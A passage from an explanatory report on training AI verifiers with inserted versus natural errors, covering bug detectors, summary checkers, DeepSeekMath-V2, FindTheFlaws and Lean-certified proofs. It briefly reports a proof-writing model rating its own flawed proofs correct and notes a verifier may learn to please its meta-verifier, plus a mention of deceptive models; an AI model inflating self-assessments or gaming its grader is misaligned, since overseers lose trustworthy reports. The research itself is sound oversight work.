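- On real summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it was about 75%.
- On real summaries from XSum, a collection of one-sentence BBC summaries, it was 51–54%.

The checkers did so poorly on XSum because the summarising models' mistakes differed from the alterations used in training. About 60% of the errors by one of these models, BART, added information that was not in the article, whereas the alterations mostly garbled information already there. Goyal and Durrett also tried a more natural source of errors, the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model, assuming it would often contain a mistake. Checkers trained on these outputs did no better on the news articles and were still close to chance on XSum.

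Inserting the types of error that models make does not guarantee that training will carry over to models' own errors either. In *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020) based their artificial errors on an analysis of real ones. Their model corrected some real summaries, but they still found transfer from artificial errors "very challenging".

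All of these systems are far weaker than current language models, which have learned much more about code and language before they are trained to find errors. The drops may be a different size in current models, but the reasons for them, different errors and a different proportion of errors, still apply.

### Ways to reduce the mismatch

#### Adding natural errors

The simplest remedy is to include some natural errors in training. A study by He and colleagues compared several ways of using about 150,000 inserted bugs of each type and a few hundred real ones. The table covers two types of bug, a wrong variable and a wrong operator (such as < in place of >).

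| Training data | Wrong variable, precision | Wrong variable, recall | Wrong operator, precision | Wrong operator, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs only | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Both at once | 5.7% | 24.1% | 13.0% | 41.6% |
| Inserted bugs, then inserted bugs among mostly correct code | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Inserted bugs, then real bugs among mostly correct code | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

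Training on all the data at once helped little, because the inserted wrong-variable bugs outnumbered the real ones by more than 200 to 1. Training on inserted bugs first and real ones afterwards worked much better. The fourth row shows that part of the improvement in precision came just from training on realistic amounts of correct code, but real bugs improved precision further and also raised recall.

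Inserted bugs were still useful, because a detector trained only on real wrong-variable bugs never flagged anything. Even the best detector, which was trained in two stages, found only one in seven of these bugs. When He and colleagues ran this detector on new open-source code and inspected 100 of its wrong-variable warnings, they found 50 bugs, 10 lesser code-quality problems and 40 false alarms.

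They also tried BugLab, a system that learns which bugs to insert. When training included no real bugs, a detector trained on BugLab's bugs had even lower precision than one trained on randomly inserted bugs. When training on BugLab's bugs was followed by training on real ones, recall on wrong operators rose from 12% to 32%, but detection of wrong variables did not improve. Learning which errors to insert may therefore help mainly when training on natural errors follows.

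Training on a small number of labelled natural errors can make a checker much more accurate. With 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries, Goyal and Durrett raised accuracy from near chance to 78.7%. Reaching that figure required labels that marked which words were wrong. With labels for whole summaries only, the same kind of checker reached 70.9% and a simpler one 65.6%. The best checker trained on XSum scored 55.9% on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, so training on natural errors from one source may not prepare a checker for those from another.

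#### A second stage on a model's own errors

In *Deductive Beam Search*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier in two stages without paying for labels. In the first stage, they made three kinds of wrong step from GSM8K solutions by changing a number, using a later step too early, or taking a step from an unrelated problem. They then trained the verifier to rank the correct step above all three.

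In the second stage, Llama2-7b wrote ten possible next steps at a given point. The verifier scored them, and the step whose score fell most replaced the changed number as the negative sample. Training then continued at a lower learning rate, so that the verifier would adapt to real mistakes without losing what it had learned.

The finished verifier chose among candidate steps as models generated them. On GSM8K, this raised Llama2-7b's accuracy from 22.0% to 31.2% and ChatGPT's from 68.8% to 75.9%. Zhu and colleagues did not test the first-stage verifier on its own, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the second stage.

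Like filtering with a second model, this selection rule leaves out most of the errors that the verifier misses. Nothing confirms that the chosen steps are wrong, either. A valid step might get a low score just because it is unusual, and further training would then teach the verifier to reject it.

#### Refreshing the data as the solver changes

A solver's errors change as it improves, so a developer who trains a solver and a verifier together has to keep collecting new ones. Wu and colleagues point out that using the solver's own errors requires a fast and accurate way to recognise them, such as a good process reward model, which is what the developer is trying to build.

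Tests can at least identify failed solutions in code, and answer keys can do the same in mathematics with known answers. Elsewhere, a compromise is to insert new errors into the solver's latest correct solutions, as Cooper does at every training step. The verifier then trains on examples of the solver's current style and methods, though the inserted errors may still fall where the solver would not make them.

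Another option is to prompt a model to write more natural errors. In early experiments, Wu and colleagues found this hard to control, because the model often announced that it was making a mistake or wrote an implausible one. More capable models follow such instructions better, but even a natural-looking error may not be one the solver makes.

#### Testing on natural errors

A test on natural errors shows whether a verifier works, regardless of how it was trained. Goyal and Durrett found that accuracy on held-out altered summaries stayed constant during training, while accuracy on real ones fluctuated widely. Using the first measure to decide when to stop training would therefore have been close to choosing at random. A set of labelled natural errors is useful for such tests even when it is too small to train on.

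The test in *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) excludes inserted errors because these may not represent the mistakes models make. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent Olympiad-level problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, had scored 78.3 at finding the first error on *ProcessBench*, but it scored 37.3 on the new test. Both tests contain only natural errors, so inserted errors in the tests cannot explain the difference. The new problems are harder, most of them ask for more than a single answer, and a step must be properly justified to count as correct. The solutions also come from much stronger models than those in *ProcessBench*, and weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. A good score on natural errors from 2024 is therefore weak evidence that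 a verifier can check current models.

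## How does the asymmetry change with the difficulty of the problem and the strength of the model?

Natural errors best match what a verifier will have to judge, but a developer can collect them only when the solver fails. Problems that are harder for a particular solver therefore yield more natural errors and fewer correct solutions.

### The cost of sampling

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. Its first correct solution comes on attempt k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, so it takes 1/p attempts on average. By the same reasoning, its first wrong solution takes 1/(1 − p) attempts on average.

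| Chance of solving, p | Attempts per positive | Attempts per natural negative | Chance that 16 attempts include both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 1.02 | 28% |
| 20% | 5 | 1.25 | 97% |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | over 99.9% |
| 98% | 1.02 | 50 | 28% |

Correct solutions take more attempts to find than natural errors only in the top half of the table. Inserting errors saves the most attempts on problems that the model almost always solves, where a natural error takes 50 attempts to find. About a third of the edits by Chen and colleagues' trained generator passed the solver test, so a valid inserted error took about three edits. On a problem that the model almost always fails, nearly every attempt produces a natural error, while inserting one requires a correct solution that takes 50 attempts to find.

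Assume that a share q of edits succeed and that an edit takes as much compute as an attempt. Inserting an error then takes less compute than sampling a wrong solution when the model's failure rate, 1 − p, is less than q. If q is one third, this holds for problems the model solves more than two thirds of the time. The real threshold is higher because each edit also needs testing.

A stronger model has a higher p on the same problem, so problems move down the table as models improve. Developers can look for harder problems on which the new model still fails, but these are less likely to come with an answer key or a reference solution.

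When some problems are much harder than others, the average success rate greatly understates how many attempts a model needs to get a correct solution to each problem. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 2% of the time and the other half 98% of the time. It needs about 25 attempts per problem on average, because each hard problem takes about 50, but its overall success rate of 50% would suggest only two.

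The number of attempts needed also depends on what counts as a positive. If only one in three right answers to the hardest problems has sound reasoning, a sound solution takes 150 attempts, and someone still has to identify which of the three right answers is sound.

### Problems with only one kind of solution

Shi and Jin dropped problems whose 16 sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong, to keep their critic, Heimdall, from judging solutions by problem difficulty alone. If attempts are independent, this filter would discard 72% of the problems that the solver gets right 2% of the time, and 72% of those it gets right 98% of the time.

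An editor could make the easy problems usable again by inserting an error into one of the 16 correct solutions. Editing can't recover the hard problems in the same way, because turning a wrong solution into a correct one usually means solving the problem.

More sampling helps if the model succeeds occasionally. Shi and Jin drew 256 solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, and four problems had exactly one correct solution among the 256. A program with an answer key can pick out that solution. The verifier Heimdall, which had no key, found it for one of the four problems. The other three needed spatial reasoning, a weakness of the model that Heimdall was built from.

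Even a good verifier has difficulty finding one correct solution among 256. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It would accept about 13 of the 255 wrong solutions, so only about 7% of accepted solutions would be correct. Running it again helps only with mistakes that vary between attempts. Voting over repeated critiques raised Heimdall's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 94.5% to about 97.5%, where it levelled off.

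The success rate p doesn't determine how hard the solutions are to judge, either. On one problem that the solver got right 67% of the time, Heimdall misjudged 17 of 64 solutions.

### When no correct solution is known

For an unsolved problem, p may be zero for every available model, and then no number of attempts will produce a correct solution. An unsolved problem also has no certified solution to insert an error into.

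An editor can still insert an error into an unchecked solution. If the new step really is wrong, the altered copy is incorrect whether or not the original was correct, so it can serve as a negative sample. The original may contain errors of its own, so it cannot be used as a positive sample. Those errors may also come before the inserted one, so the location of the first error in the altered copy is unknown.

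What the editor does have is a relative label, which says that the original is better than the copy. The pairwise loss needs nothing more. Relative labels are also much more likely to be right than absolute ones. Take a 20-step solution in which each step is independently correct 95% of the time:

- The whole solution is flawless 36% of the time, so "correct" would usually be the wrong label.
- A step chosen at random is correct 95% of the time, so an error inserted there nearly always replaces a sound step with an unsound one.
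- The chosen step and all the steps before it are correct 61% of the time. Only then does the recorded position mark the first error.

A reward model trained only on such pairs learns only to rank solutions, so on a hard problem its top choice may be the least bad of several wrong ones. The pairs also differ at a single step, but a developer with several attempts at an unsolved problem usually has to compare different approaches.

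Even the relative label can fail. Suppose nobody knew the answer to the counting problem, and an editor altered an unchecked solution to it.

- **The step was already wrong.** If the solution gives 7 multiples of 15 and the editor changes this to 8, both versions are wrong and neither is clearly better. If the editor happens to change it to 6, the edit repairs the solution and the label is backwards.
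- **The solution had already failed.** If an earlier step rests on a method that can't work, a later slip makes little difference. A process reward model that counts every step after the first error as false would give the old step and the new one the same label.
- **The errors cancel.** If the solution counts 34 multiples of 3, it ends in 34 + 20 − 6 = 48. Changing the 6 to a 7 adds a false step but gives 47, the right answer. The copy is then worse by its steps and better by its result.

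Confirming that the edit is an error is also harder. Comparing the new step with the old one works only if the old one was right, and continuing from both steps to see which leads to the right answer requires an answer key. Some false steps can still be refuted directly, as 7 × 15 = 105 refutes a count of 7, but a doubtful inference in the middle of a research-level proof usually can't be.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: more checking in place of a reference solution

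A developer who needs absolute labels for hard proofs can use more computation to check them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* for proofs in ordinary language, using natural errors and no reference solutions.

They began with human labels. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs for problems drawn from a set of 17,503, and experts scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound one with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scored 0. The verifier then learned to list a proof's flaws and give it a score. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, the reward for a critique in the right format was

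1 − |s′ − s|.

This reward has the same weakness as rewarding a bare verdict, because a verifier earns the full reward for scoring a bad proof 0 even if it invents the flaw it reports. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of the critique. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier supplied those ratings, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly.

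#### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the model that wrote the proofs improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed more time to find them. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with this procedure:

1. The verifier writes n independent critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verification step examines each critique that reports a flaw m times. A critique counts as valid if most of these checks confirm its findings.
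3. If at least k valid critiques give the lowest score that any critique gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no reported flaw survives the checks, the label is 1.
5. Any other proof goes to an expert or is left out.

Suppose k is 2 and two of eight critiques score a proof 0. If the checks confirm both, the label is 0. If they confirm only one, the proof gets no automatic label. If they confirm none, and no other critique reports a real flaw, the label is 1.

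The procedure relies on the fact that a single wrong step invalidates a proof, while a correct proof needs every step to be right. Checking a reported flaw is easier than searching a proof for one, so a negative label has direct evidence behind it, while a positive label rests on repeated failure to find a flaw. If each critique has an independent 10% chance of catching a certain flaw, 64 critiques will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time (0.9^64). But if the verifier cannot detect that kind of flaw, more critiques will not help, and Heimdall's accuracy levels off in a way that suggests such flaws exist.

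In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no rate of agreement.

#### Training a model to admit its errors

The verifier's scores then served as rewards for a model that writes proofs. When this model had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the quality of the self-assessment at 0.24. A model that writes a worthless proof receives 0.24 if it describes the flaws accurately and 0 if it rates the proof perfect.

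For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one by writing 64 critiques of it. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. Experts judged that it solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam Competition, where the best human score was 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified real flaws in its own proofs.

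These results show that a verifier trained without reference solutions can guide a model to correct proofs of very hard competition problems. They measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the automatic labels contributed. The competition problems also had known solutions, which help experts grade the proofs, so labels for unsolved problems are harder to audit.

### FindTheFlaws: known errors in fields that need experts

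In medicine or law, no program can check an argument, and a lay reader often can't either. Research on scalable oversight studies how people or weaker models can supervise models that know more than they do. It needs test material from fields like these with the errors already marked. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five collections of such material, covering medicine, science and mathematics, programming, law, surgery, and Lojban, a constructed language with a strict grammar.

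One collection builds on 191 graduate-level science questions. For each question, GPT-4 drafted a step-by-step version of the correct explanation and a flawed solution that argued for a wrong answer. Experts, most of them with doctorates, reviewed both. They revised or rewrote 45 of the 191 correct solutions (24%) but changed 165 of the 198 flawed drafts (83%). The 198 include drafts for seven questions later marked unreliable.

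The two tasks behind this apparent reversal of the usual asymmetry were not equally demanding. The correct versions started from an explanation the question's author had already written. The flawed versions had to fool a non-expert who could search the internet and use a calculator, and they had to contain a first error that other experts would agree on. For some questions, the experts thought this was impossible until they changed one of the wrong answer choices. Someone who only wanted a wrong solution would have needed far fewer revisions.

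#### Labels that experts disagree on

The medical collection contains natural errors. Recchia and colleagues chose 319 multiple-choice questions so that GPT-4 had answered 80% of them incorrectly. Two clinicians then reviewed its reasoning on each question and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. For 97 questions (30%), neither clinician chose the answer in the official key. The question may have been too hard, the key may have been wrong, or medical practice may differ between countries. Recchia and colleagues marked these questions as unreliable and left them out of their tests.

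As in *Variation in Verification*, selecting questions that models get wrong also selects questions with faulty answer keys. As questions get harder, a larger share of the apparent errors may be disagreements about what is correct.

#### Finding the flaw

In a 2026 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues tested eight models, the newest from spring 2025. The table shows how often the best model on each task identified the flaw that an expert had marked. Another model judged whether the tested model's description of the flaw matched the expert's.

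| Material | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Medical reasoning | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
| Arguments about code with a wrong verdict | 76.8% | 59.6% (human expert) |
| Arguments about code with a right verdict but faulty reasons | 40.1% | 26.4% (human expert) |
| Graduate-level science solutions | 69.1% | 78.5% (o3, also given a correct solution) |

Models and people both did much worse without a wrong conclusion as a clue, though experts also disagreed more about what the flaw was. The last row suggests that a reference solution helps a model locate errors, and unsolved problems don't have one. The two uncertainty ranges overlap, so the size of that benefit is unclear.

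In medicine, a single clinician did worse than the best model at finding flaws that a group of clinicians had established, so one expert is a weak source of new labels for a strong model's work. Recchia and colleagues also warn that deliberately inserted flaws may differ from those in the output of deceptive models.

### Machine-checked proofs in late 2026

In formal mathematics, models can now produce correct proofs, the positive examples for training a verifier, for harder problems than before. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, an internal model solved ten research problems and then wrote a Lean proof of each result. Finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in computation in total. In September, OpenAI's model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down, and Scientific American reported that this proof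 also had a Lean certificate.

The largest release came on October 6, with 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven produced a publishable result, though not always a full solution. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of three hours of computation by ChatGPT Pro. If the attempts on the other problems took as long, the total was about 32 hours per result, which is still very little for a research-level positive sample.

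Estimates of the share of results with a Lean proof range from about a third, in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, to 42%, in the count by Leech and colleagues. The rest depend on ordinary checking. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By October 10, it had also repaired 14 proofs.

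Certification has also become fast. On October 18, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus. The Lean version was complete the next day, according to 杨 (2026) of the Chinese news site DoNews. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's models took 11 days in September to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours.

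#### What this changes for training verifiers

A long proof of a hard theorem can now become a certified positive sample within days, and an editor can then corrupt it like any other correct proof. This removes the main obstacle for hard problems, at least those that models can solve and express in Lean. It remains for the roughly 90% of problems on which OpenAI's model produced nothing to publish.

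Formalisation also checks the reference solutions that developers rely on. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages, the company Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, but they were natural human errors in work that experts had accepted, so they could serve as realistic negative samples with known locations.

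Natural errors by the strongest models are harder for outsiders to obtain. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results and left out the failed attempts on thousands of problems. Those attempts would be valuable negative examples for training verifiers, since they show where a very capable model goes wrong.

Two tasks still need informal judgement. The first is to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet done this for the October results as a whole. It is quick for some results, such as a theorem about the Riemann zeta function whose formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition, although the paper runs to 199 pages. The second task is to connect the Lean proof to the written one. A certificate shows that the theorem is true, but a sentence in the accompanying manuscript can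 still be wrong, so the certificate alone does not make every written step a positive sample.

#### What it leaves unchanged

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on October 26, announced three discoveries. The results in mathematics and computer science have Lean proofs, which can be checked mechanically. The third concerns the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and physicists are reviewing it by reading the argument.

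Most reasoning outside mathematics and code is in the same position as the physics result, and much of it has no agreed standard of proof for reviewers to apply. Better models will write more correct solutions in these fields, but developers will still need experts, repeated model checks or both to identify them. Wrong solutions will be rarer and probably subtler. This will make inserted errors more useful as a supplement, but it will also be harder to confirm that the solutions they are inserted into are sound.
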